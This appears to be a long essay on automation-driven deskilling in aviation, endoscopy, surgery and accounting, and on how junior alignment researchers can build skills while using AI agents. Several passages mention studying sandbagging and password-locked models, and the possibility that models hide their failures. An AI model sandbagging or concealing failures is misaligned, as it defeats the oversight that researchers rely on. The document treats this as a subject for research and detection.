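Airline pilots now spend much of a flight supervising computers. An autopilot moves the controls, a flight director shows which way to steer when the pilot flies by hand, and a flight management computer follows the route. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and took these systems away in different combinations. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours.

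The pilots' ability to read the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, yet the group didn't do significantly worse with both off during the arrival or the approach. On arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from 7 of 48 assigned speeds, compared with 4 of 48 when the autopilot was flying. With numbers this small, the test could have missed a moderate loss of skill. The pilots had more trouble when they had to break off a landing and climb away, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two conditions without the autopilot.

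The pilots were worse at the mental side of flying. Without the flight management computer, they had to navigate by radio beacon, which none of them had kept practising. Nearly all could still tune in a beacon and fly to it. But seven misjudged where to break off the landing by two nautical miles or more, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot made none of the navigation errors Casner and colleagues recorded. The pilots seem to have remembered how to use the equipment but lost the habit of checking the chart, working out where they were and planning the next step.

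Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the automatic warnings and gave the pilots faulty instruments. The pilots noticed 47 of the 48 faults but often handled them badly, so noticing a problem and diagnosing it are evidently different skills. When the altimeter lagged, five pilots didn't compare it with the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

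The study can't show how much the pilots' skills had declined, because nobody had given them the same test earlier in their careers. It did find some evidence that attention matters. About every two minutes during the flight, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about flying. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56), and this accounted for about 30% of the variation between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that people keep their mental skills if they follow along while the machine works. This is plausible, but it rests on a correlation among 16 people, and pilots who are easily distracted may always have been worse at navigating.

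### Finding polyps without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish clinics introduced one at the end of 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and in the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

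Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. On days without AI after its introduction, the rate was 22.4% in 648 examinations, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With AI, the rate was 25.3%, still below the original rate, but not significantly so after adjustment for differences between patients.

This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could explain the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it, and adjusting for age and sex made little difference. A more serious objection is that the clinics became much busier. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795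 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), thinks this extra work may have caused the drop. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped settle the question. They also point out that rates fell most at the clinics where they had initially been highest, as would happen if those clinics had just had a lucky few months.

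If AI did cause the drop, the doctors probably hadn't forgotten how to recognise an adenoma, since they had 27.6 years of experience on average and the second period lasted only three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors came to rely on the AI's prompts and were less focused without them. This effect resembles the one in the short experiments, where people gave up sooner after working with AI, and it might wear off quickly.

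A Norwegian trial found little sign of harm. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure doctors can record without waiting for a laboratory.

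| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rate without AI was about the same at the end as at the beginning, so AI had neither taught them much nor done them noticeable harm. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later performance from doctors who had trained with AI, but the study included only six people.

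Pedersen and colleagues explain the difference from Poland partly by timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any lapse in attention had time to pass. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable benefit from using AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

However, the trial doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the bottom of the confidence interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, close to the drop in Poland. The less experienced doctors kept learning over the years of the trial, which could have hidden some harm.

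### Surgeons who qualified without the practice

In open surgery, residents (doctors in specialist training) work alongside the surgeon and do more of the operation as they improve. In robotic surgery, the surgeon controls the instruments from a console, needs much less help, and can do the resident's share of the work. Unlike Bainbridge's automated plants, the robot doesn't operate by itself.

For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Matthew Beane spent two years observing robotic and traditional surgery at five sites, and interviewed people about surgical training at 13 leading teaching hospitals. He found that the approved way of learning, taking a gradually larger part in real operations, worked in open surgery but mostly failed in robotic surgery. He told UC Santa Barbara that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice".

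Robotic surgery also changes what happens after a trainee makes a mistake. In open surgery, a resident who loses control of one step can still help with the next. A resident quoted by Medical Xpress (2018) said that when the surgeon takes over the robot, the trainee can only sit and think about what they did wrong, "like a kid sitting in the corner with a dunce cap".

A small minority of residents learned well anyway, in ways their hospitals didn't officially approve. Some specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of their general training. Some practised with simulators and videos when they were supposed to be learning in the operating room. Some took on operations near the limit of their ability with little supervision. The other residents struggled, but finished their residencies with the same legal right to perform robotic surgery.

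Beane's evidence comes mostly from observation and interviews, so it shows how trainees lost practice much better than it measures how well they later operated. Hospitals have also had time to respond. CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado, describes a class where residents who had previously assisted at the bedside practise at the console, and one resident called it "low stakes".

The surgical case is the clearest precedent for never-skilling. Residents lost practice as an unintended result of a tool that let surgeons work without their help. Similarly, a senior researcher who has an agent write a scoring script takes away practice that a junior colleague would once have had.

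### The accounting firm that lost its software

Accountants have to spread the cost of equipment over the years a company uses it. If a company buys a server for €10,000 and expects it to last five years, it might record a cost of €2,000 a year. If it sells the server for €5,000 after three years, the server's value in the books is still €4,000, so the accountant records a gain of €1,000. Software can do all this automatically, and an accountant who only sees the finished entries may gradually forget how to work them out.

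*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) studies a firm whose accountants' skills eroded over several years. When the firm replaced its highly automated software with a less automated program, the accountants could not do the work. This caused major problems for clients, according to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe the decline as a loop. As people relied more on the software, they became complacent. They paid less attention to it, did less to maintain their own knowledge, and checked its output less carefully. This weakened their understanding of the work, which made them more dependent on the software. One accountant said that with automation, "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things". Staff and managers may not notice such a loss while the software is running.

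This is a case study of one firm, with no test of the accountants' skills before and after. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the firm's accounting manager still considered the software very beneficial and blamed his team's complacency. He may have been right about the benefit, because if the software saved work for years and the disruption lasted a few months, the firm could have come out ahead, though its clients might disagree. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues thought the problem was that the accountants remained responsible for work they no longer understood.

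### Comparing the cases with alignment research

Four factors help explain why automation damages skills more in some jobs than in others: how often the machine fails, how visible its failures are, how quickly people get feedback, and whether anyone makes them practise without the machine. The entries below are rough judgments.

| People | How often the machine fails | How visible failure is | How quickly feedback comes | Whether unaided practice is required |
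|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots | Rarely | Usually high | Seconds or minutes | Partly: they need recent flying and regular training, but often choose whether to turn automation off |
| Endoscopists | Regularly, through false alarms and missed polyps | Low for a missed polyp | Days for a polyp they remove, perhaps years for one they miss | Not normally, though the Polish clinics had days without AI |
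| Surgical trainees | Rarely, and a surgeon controls it | High, because the surgeon is watching | Immediately, if they get to operate | On paper, but many qualified with too little |
| Accountants | Apparently rarely | Low until the firm withdrew the software | Slowly | No |
| Alignment researchers | Often on open-ended work | Low for silent errors | Minutes for a crash, months or never for a wrong conclusion | No regulator or licence requires it |

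Frequent failures give people practice. Bainbridge notes that operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of practice controlling the process. Alignment researchers still get this kind of practice if they read what their agents produce. Suppose a researcher reads five scripts a week and one in ten has a serious error. They will see an error every two weeks on average. If agents improve until only one script in 200 has a serious error, the average gap grows to 40 weeks, and the researcher may well stop looking before the next one appears.

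Alignment research is most like endoscopy in how hard mistakes are to see, because a missed polyp and a misread answer both leave a result that looks normal. But endoscopists can compare their adenoma detection rate with their colleagues' rates or their own past rate, and a falling rate is a warning even if nobody knows which polyps they missed. Alignment researchers have no comparable figure. A low rate of reported bugs could mean that a team writes good code or that it has stopped finding its bugs.

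Alignment researchers can discover that a training run has crashed almost as quickly as a pilot discovers a mistake, but they can take as long as an accountant to discover that a conclusion is wrong. They could therefore lose the ability to interpret results long before the ability to keep experiments running.

Chess is a good example of what required practice can do. Players have trained for years with programs that can beat any human, but tournament rules require them to play without help. A player who relies entirely on the program at home will probably discover at the next tournament that their own play is weak. Researchers rarely face such a test, because they can use AI in their actual work. Practice also has to resemble the failures that people will meet. The pilots who said they had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the other pilots on the three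 faults, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

The four features can't predict how much skill people will lose. Polish and Norwegian endoscopists had similar jobs and tools, but the two studies had different results. Pilots get fast feedback and usually notice faults, but they still navigated poorly without the computer. It also seems to matter whether people keep thinking about the task while the machine does it.

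### Where the analogy breaks

Researchers usually have much more time than pilots. A pilot with a false airspeed reading has to act at once, while a researcher with a suspicious score can stop the project and spend a week relearning how the data-loading code works. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. Rusty skills should therefore harm researchers less, provided they notice something is wrong.

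An agent also leaves code and logs that a second person can check a year later, whereas an endoscopist can't re-examine a part of the bowel that the camera passed too quickly. These records help only if somebody checks them, and reviewers are already short of time.

Alignment researchers are less likely than the accountants to lose their AI systems altogether, but they may have to stop using a particular model if they suspect it of deception. If no other model is good enough to write the team's analysis code, the researchers could be in much the same position as the accountants when their conclusions matter most.

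Alignment researchers' work also changes faster than that of pilots or endoscopists. Landing an aircraft or finding a polyp takes much the same skill from year to year, but a method for detecting sandbagging may be out of date within a year or two. So some of the skills alignment researchers lose would have become useless anyway.

Alignment researchers are worse off than people in any of the other professions in one respect, because the models they study might try to hide their failures. An autopilot's failures can be hard to see, but the autopilot doesn't try to hide them. Researchers can build the software around an agent so that crashes and missing data are obvious, as Bainbridge recommended, but they can't expect a sandbagging model to fail obviously.

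## Entry-level work and the training of junior researchers

Junior researchers have usually joined alignment projects by doing apprenticeship tasks, which are small, useful jobs that senior researchers give them partly because the work teaches them. Agents can now do much of this work, which saves the team time but may deprive junior researchers of practice, as surgical robots deprived surgical trainees of it.

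### What small tasks teach

In the sandbagging project, a newcomer might have started with any of these:

| Task | What the team gets | What the junior learns |
|---|---|---|
| Run the baseline of simply telling each model to do its best | A score for the new method to beat | How often a simple method is good enough, and how easily a careless baseline flatters a new one |
| Replicate the noise-injection result on another model | Some idea of whether the method generalises | Which details papers leave out, and how far to trust a published number |
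| Clean the biology questions | A dataset without duplicates or disputed answers | What the questions and replies look like, and how a score can be wrong |
| Plot the results | A figure for the paper | How much scores normally vary, so that a strange one stands out |
| Write notes on the literature | A summary | Who has tried what, and which claims rest on very little |

The last column is a judgment, since there don't seem to be any measurements of what juniors learn from each task. They surely learn less from a task as they repeat it, and probably learn nothing from their fiftieth plot. If people learn most from debugging, as the experiments on programmers suggest, juniors lose the most when assistants take over replications and data cleaning.

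Small tasks also show a mentor how a junior researcher works. If the junior returns the baseline with a note saying that 40 replies came back empty and they reran them, the mentor learns that they check their results and report problems, which their CV didn't show.

### Why each team would rather use the agent

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a junior researcher takes two days to run a baseline and their mentor spends two hours explaining and reviewing the work. An agent takes an hour, and the mentor spends 30 minutes checking its work. The mentor saves an hour and a half and gets the result the same morning, so a mentor with a deadline will use the agent.

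Now suppose that 20 such tasks would turn the newcomer into a researcher who can work alone. Training them takes 30 more hours of the mentor's time than using the agent, but once trained, they save senior people in the field 200 hours over the next few years. They'll probably take a job somewhere else, though. If there is a 10% chance that they stay, the team can expect to get back only 20 hours, and it would need a 15% chance to break even. Each team therefore saves time by using the agent, even though training the newcomer would save the field as a whole 170 hours.

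Economists know this as a problem with general skills, which Gary Becker analysed. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that firms won't pay to teach workers skills they can take to a rival. Usually, juniors make the training worthwhile for the firm by doing useful work in return. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, which helps it recover the cost of training them before they leave. If AI reviews the contracts, the associate has less to offer in return for training.

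Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out when this bargain survives. It depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), a career is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could make the whole career collapse. For example, if the expert produces 8 units and the novice 2, the ratio is 4 and the career is safe. If AI improves until a novice has to produce 4 units to beat it, the ratio falls to 2. But if AI also raises the expert's output to 16, the ratio is back at 4. Better AI can therefore help or hurt a career, depending on how much it raises experts' output.

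Nobody seems to have estimated this ratio for alignment research, where training is also funded differently. MATS fellows live on grants from a third party, so their mentors don't have to earn back a salary. This removes part of Becker's problem, but it doesn't give mentors more time. Juniors can't make up for that by accepting lower pay, because in the example even an unpaid junior takes two hours of the mentor's time instead of 30 minutes.

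### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety, mostly on the technical side. The main bottleneck they described was a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality suffers, so an organisation may be unable to take on more juniors even when it has the money. Some larger organisations, by contrast, had room for more people but couldn't get internal approval to hire them.

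Organisations short of supervisors become extremely selective. They look for people who can contribute immediately with little supervision, which usually means experienced researchers. Because a bad hire would do them serious harm, they give more weight to having worked with the candidate, or to a strong reference from a trusted colleague, than to credentials, interviews or even publications. A newcomer without connections therefore needs somebody to supervise them before anyone will hire them, and fellowships have become the main way to arrange this.

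The interviewees thought AI was making the shortage worse. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years and that they were moving towards agents that build whole features. These teams found that senior engineers used the agents far better because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, while junior engineers often accepted the code and built on it until somebody had to rewrite the result. MATS concludes that automation may raise the level of skill people need to contribute, because judging and correcting AI's work becomes more valuable.

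This evidence is mostly senior people's opinions of junior people, and MATS calls its report a synthesis of impressions. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code sessions, novices lagged behind but people with intermediate expertise didn't, so less expertise may be needed than the interviewees believe, at least for everyday coding.

Three of MATS's six recommendations would help employers identify good researchers. Programmes could observe candidates for longer, since three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. They could run four-week work trials purely for assessment, which would let them screen four to five times as many people, though they would produce less research. Mentors could write structured evaluations of a fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence, because professors tend to describe all their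 students as brilliant.

The other half concern training. Fellows could practise on shared computing clusters and large codebases, where they would have to coordinate with other engineers. People going into governance could work inside real policy processes, for instance in a congressional office. Everyone could get a broader grounding in the field, including forecasting, the economics of computing power, and which threats are plausible.

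These ideas are sensible, and better-prepared fellows would need less of senior researchers' time. But none of the ideas would directly give senior researchers more time to mentor, which is odd because their time is the main bottleneck.

The interviewees' expectations are also discouraging for newcomers. Most of the technical organisations still wanted Iterators, who run experiments quickly, but expected Connectors, who open up new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years. Kidd, who co-directs MATS, predicted in early 2026 that Amplifiers, who manage and support other researchers, would be the most in demand within a year or two. These predictions differ on who will be most wanted, but both imply less demand for people who mainly run experiments that others designed. MATS hasn't formally checked how accurate the predictions from its 2024 interviews were.

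### Fellowships and the jobs after them

Many people still want to enter the field. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts on hiring, 2,000 to 2,500 people should graduate from research fellowships in 2026. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to unpublished research. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd says MATS recently accepted 4–5% of the people who filled in the first form, and about 7% of those who went on to apply to particular mentors.

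A 3% acceptance rate understates an applicant's chance of getting into a programme, because people can apply to several. Someone who applied to ten would have a 26% chance of getting into at least one if the decisions were independent, but they aren't, since a weak application will probably fail everywhere.

Getting a job afterwards may be the bigger obstacle. Kidd cites an estimate that the AI safety field grows by about 25% a year, while applications to MATS grow by 40–70%. At 25% growth, the field would already have to employ 8,000 people to create 2,000 new jobs in a year. It is almost certainly much smaller, though there is no reliable count for 2026. Some fellows attend more than one programme or already have a job, and people who leave the field free up positions, which reduces the mismatch slightly.

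MATS's own record looks much better. Kidd says 80% of its 446 past fellows found permanent work in AI safety, counting independent researchers who live on grants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that MATS is prestigious and may place its fellows better than most programmes do. The paper's 80% figure also covers only people who took part before 2025, when employers had more use for people who could run experiments, so it's a poor guide to how the 2026 fellows will fare.

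Many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, so adding places wouldn't necessarily help. Kidd says fast-growing organisations mainly consider whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management. He recalls that one person on Anthropic's alignment team had 18 people reporting to them. Meeting each of them for an hour a week would take up nearly half of a 40-hour week.

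The evidence for a shortage of mentors is less independent than it looks. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* relies heavily on Kidd and MATS, as it acknowledges. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, from January 2026, also reports a shortage of research managers and a growing need for mid-career people to oversee AI's work. Its main source is a conversation with Kidd, though it says other leaders report much the same. Nobody in these sources claims that the field has more mentors than it needs.

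### Young workers in other occupations

Data on entry-level work is much better for other occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering several million American workers up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with and divided them into five groups.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Older workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses.

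Employment of young people fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them, rather than because more of them left or lost their jobs. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people tend to use AI to automate tasks instead of working alongside it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from textbooks more easily than knowledge they gain through practice. For example, an agent could use textbook knowledge to run a baseline from a published method, while a mentor would draw on experience to sense that the baseline is too weak.

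None of this measures alignment research, which employs far too few people to affect the figures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of people in each occupation who have a degree cuts this difference to 9 points, and also controlling for interest rates and remote work cuts it to 8, which isn't statistically significant. Education might be the real explanation, or it might be part of how AI has its effect, because occupations that require degrees also involve the most textbook knowledge.

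Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, point out that AI and remote work affect mostly the same occupations, such as software development, with a rank correlation of 0.77. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries from 2017 to 2025. When they considered AI and remote work separately, a two-standard-deviation increase in exposure to either one predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires going to juniors. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI mostly disappeared.

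The timing supports the remote-work explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that junior hiring began to decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. But the two studies don't fully agree. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, the gap only shrank from 18 to 15 points. One study tracks the number of young people employed, while the other tracks the junior share of new hires. Lambert and Schindler's data also stop in 2025, and they don't rule out large effects of AI on employment. Remote work probably explains a good part of the early decline, but the widening of the gap up to mid-2026 is harder to attribute to it.

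The remote-work explanation may be as relevant to alignment as the AI one. Lambert and Schindler think remote work hurts juniors by making them harder to supervise and slowing their learning. If so, employers are avoiding juniors because supervising them is demanding, which is the same reason AI safety organisations gave MATS.

### What juniors can do with agents

Agents also let juniors do work they couldn't have done before. In 2023, a newcomer to the sandbagging project might have spent a month on one baseline. A newcomer today could test three detection methods on sixteen models in that time and see how the parts of a project fit together. They would make more decisions about what to test and find out sooner which ones were bad.

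One fellow who attended MATS from January to March 2026 had never used a GPU before the programme. They soon learned that 32 GPUs for half an hour cost the same as two GPUs for eight hours, and began getting results in 30 minutes instead of overnight. When they had Claude work on four serious experiments at once, all four had critical flaws in their logic because the fellow couldn't keep track of them, so they went back to running two at a time.

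This fellow was doing work that used to come much later in a career, and the agents' mistakes gave them practice in experimental design. For example, when the fellow asked Claude to arrange blind reviews of a dataset, it put the behaviour that reviewers were supposed to guess in the file name. Somebody who catches that will probably remember what a blind review is for. But we only know about the mistake because the fellow caught it, and another fellow might have accepted the review and learned nothing.

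Kidd thinks young people have a good chance of being unusually skilled with the latest tools, since the tools are new to everyone and young people have used them constantly. This and what employers told MATS about senior engineers can both be true, because a junior can be quicker at setting up six agents but worse at noticing that one has trained on the test questions. Kidd also says that fellows with earlier research experience do much better at MATS on average.

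### Fewer questions for senior colleagues

AI has also changed whom juniors ask for help. In Anthropic's 2025 staff interviews, which were mostly about software development, one person said they asked more questions than before but now took 80–90% of them to Claude. A senior employee was sad that junior colleagues came to them less often, but believed the juniors got better answers and learned faster.

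For routine questions, asking an AI assistant is clearly better than asking a colleague. A junior researcher who doesn't understand an error message gets an answer in seconds, without interrupting anyone or worrying about looking stupid. They may ask ten questions where they would have asked two before.

But a mentor also learns from a question what the junior is doing. If a junior asks how to make a training run use less memory, an AI assistant will probably explain how. A mentor might ask why they are training a model at all when rescoring the old replies would answer the research question. The MATS fellow had a meeting like this every week, and sometimes learned there that a whole day's work could never have succeeded, even though Claude had been available all that day.

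Mentors also learn how capable juniors are by answering their questions, and they need to know this to write the references that employers rely on. If a junior brings only finished results, the mentor can't easily tell how much of the thinking was the junior's.

If AI assistants answer junior researchers' routine questions, each mentor might be able to supervise more people. Suppose a mentor has 12 hours a week, and each junior needs one hour for routine questions and two for reviewing results. The mentor can take four juniors, or six if an AI assistant answers all the routine questions. But juniors with agents also produce more results, and if reviewing those results takes three hours per junior instead of two, the mentor is back to four.

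## Learning research skills while using AI

Junior researchers will use AI agents for much of their work, so they need to know which ways of using agents also build their skills. They can't tell from the finished work, because how well someone does with AI can differ greatly from how well they do later without it. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* found that learning with AI raised programming students' exam scores by about three quarters of a standard deviation when the exams allowed AI, but had no detectable effect when they didn't.

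*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that the biggest datasets on AI use have millions of observations but no measure of learning, while the experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants. None of the trials below tested whether people would notice errors in an AI's work, and the tests they gave without AI are only a rough substitute for measuring that skill.

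### A chatbot that gives answers and a tutor that gives hints

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a randomized trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised problems and took an exam without notes or AI. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some also had a plain chatbot running GPT-4, and some had a tutor with guardrails. The tutor also ran on GPT-4, but its prompt included the correct solution and common mistakes for each problem, along with instructions to give hints without revealing the full answer.

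Students scored 48% higher in practice with the plain chatbot than with books alone, and 127% higher with the guarded tutor. In the exam, those who had practised with the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same. According to the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the chatbot group scored about 5 marks out of 100 lower in the exam, and the standard error implies a range from roughly 1 to 10.

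The students with the chatbot seem to have copied from it. Most of them asked for the answer, and the chatbot's answers were right only 51% of the time. When its reasoning was wrong, students did worse on that practice problem but not detectably worse on the matching exam problem, so they probably weren't learning wrong methods from it. They also didn't realise that they had learned less. Students with the guarded tutor wrongly thought it had improved their exam performance.

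A current model would make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but this would make copying more tempting. The result still gives junior researchers a good reason to ask for hints. However, the guarded tutor only prevented the harm and didn't teach students more than their books did. Bastani and colleagues added the solutions and the hints together, so the trial can't separate their effects. In research, nobody can give the tutor a correct solution in advance, and a junior researcher with a deadline can always switch back to an assistant that does the work.

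### When an AI tutor improves learning

Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, got a much better result with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student learned one topic, surface tension or fluid flow, with an AI tutor and the other in a class where students worked on problems with experienced instructors. Students learned significantly more in less time with the tutor, according to the version published in 2025, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*. Liang, in *AI tutoring outperforms active learning*, puts the gain with the tutor at more than twice the gain in class.

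The tutor followed the same teaching principles as the class, and its instructions included step-by-step answers, so it was more like the guarded tutor in Turkey than like the plain chatbot. But it introduced new material, whereas the Turkish students were practising what a teacher had just reviewed. One trial also compared AI with a class, while the other compared it with books, so the tutor's design may not explain the whole difference in results.

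According to the Harvard Gazette (2024), Kestin and his colleagues recommend using AI tutors to introduce difficult material, which would leave class time for advanced problem-solving and projects. A junior researcher could likewise learn what a standard error is from an AI tutor before discussing with a mentor how many models to test. The trial provides little evidence that a tutor could teach them to choose the right experiment.

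An ordinary chatbot can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later, though the later gain was only borderline significant (p = 0.068). They also broke the rules of the first test more often, which may explain about a fifth of the immediate gain, but nobody broke the rules a week later.

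Contractor and Reyes read the students' ChatGPT conversations to see how they used it. Students who had it write for them submitted much better essays than the group without AI, but the essays they wrote by themselves a week later were no better. Students who mostly asked for explanations still had a small advantage on the later test. Shen and Tamkin's developers split in a similar way, and both comparisons have the same weakness, because people chose how to use the AI. Only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people, relied on it purely to do the work.

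### Trials with programmers

The 2026 evidence from programming is thinner. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a trial in which 54 people learned algorithms with an ordinary assistant, with a model acting as a teacher, or in an environment where they wrote, ran and debugged code with the same model's help. A week later, they tried two new problems. People who used the coding environment improved most, whether they started with high or low scores. But the environment's developers ran the trial, and each group had fewer than 20 people.

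Graduate students are closer to junior researchers. NeuronFeed summarises a study of 66 graduate students on a robotics course at EPFL, a Swiss university. One group had an AI tutor that asked them questions about their work, and the other had one that taught them to write better prompts. The two groups did about equally well while they had the tutors, but the first group did better in a later three-week project. This account is secondhand, but it fits the idea that people can get good at using a tool without learning much about the subject.

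People can quickly learn better habits for using AI. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), a randomized trial in an introductory programming course, found that brief instruction made students' prompts more focused on learning, though such prompts don't guarantee better programming.

### Practices for a junior researcher

None of these trials tested a complete way for alignment researchers to work. The five practices below are based partly on the trials and partly on judgment.

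People learn research judgment from feedback, but unless they write down a prediction before running an experiment, it's easy to believe afterwards that they expected the result. Before adding weak noise to an honest model, for example, a junior researcher might write, "80% sure the score will change by less than 3 points." If they make 20 such predictions, about 16 should come true. If only 10 do, they are almost certainly overconfident, since someone with well-judged confidence would do that badly less than 1% of the time. There is no direct evidence here that making predictions produces better researchers, but it takes only a few minutes, so a plausible argument is enough to justify it.

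Writing the core of a method by hand once has better support. In the noise experiment, the core is the few lines that add noise to a model's weights and the rule that turns a reply into a score. A junior who writes them might forget to restore the original weights between runs, so the noise builds up and each score looks worse than the last. Finding this bug teaches them to look for it in an agent's code. Several randomized trials found that people understood less when AI wrote the code, though others found no difference. None of the trials tested whether writing the core by hand once is enough.

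Explaining generated code to a mentor exposes gaps that the junior can't see. The mentor might ask what the agent's script does if a model never replies, and the junior may discover that they don't know. The Turkish trial showed that students are poor judges of what they have learned with AI, so an outside check makes sense. Bergh and Vassar found that students using ChatGPT considered 45% of the code they submitted to be their own, compared with 81% for those using web search. They recommend making students explain their work but didn't test this, so the evidence for the practice is indirect.

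The evidence on debugging alone for a set time is mixed. *DIY productive failure* reports that students in a large biology course performed better when they tried problems before being taught how to solve them, even compared with good active teaching. Liu's finding that people give up sooner after using AI is another reason to practise persisting. But Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found that students learned more with an AI tutor throughout than when they had to read a textbook for ten minutes first, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Students with the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations above those with only the textbook, while those who had to wait did not score significantly better than the textbook-only group.

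The waiting students were reading, not trying to fix anything, and the difference between the two AI groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). The result is still a good reason to keep the time limit short. Thirty minutes seems reasonable. After that, the junior writes down their best guess at the cause and asks for a hint. They can ask immediately about things that aren't worth learning, such as why a package won't install.

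Researchers can check whether they are learning a skill by periodically working without AI, for example on scripts with planted errors. This also spreads out their practice. *Counting days is a spacing incentive* describes an experiment in which some students got credit for the number of days they practised and others for the number of questions they answered. The students credited for days practised on 38.5 days, compared with 17.3 for the others. They answered only about 6% more questions, but averaged 85.3% in the final exam, compared with 81.7%. This is decent evidence for spreading practice out, but it doesn't show that an hour a week will maintain a research skill.

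The difficulty of the exercises matters too. Knowledge at Wharton describes a five-month Python course in Taipei where students whose problems adapted to their performance scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam than students who got a fixed sequence. A mentor can do something similar by planting subtler errors once a junior researcher finds the obvious ones.

### One week in the sandbagging project

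Suppose a junior researcher has a week to find out whether noise injection can distinguish password-locked models from honest ones. The hours below are invented, and the last column assumes that the researcher delegates as much as they sensibly can.

| Task | Who does it | Hours | Hours with maximum delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify the test and predict the results | The junior writes both, then asks an agent for objections | 3 | 1 |
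| Write the noise function and the scoring rule | The junior, by hand | 5 | 1 |
| Load the models, launch the runs, keep logs and draw plots | An agent, and the junior checks | 4 | 4 |
| Find and read earlier work | An agent searches, and the junior reads the five best papers | 6 | 6 |
| Fix bugs | The junior, alone for 30 minutes per bug | 2 | 1 |
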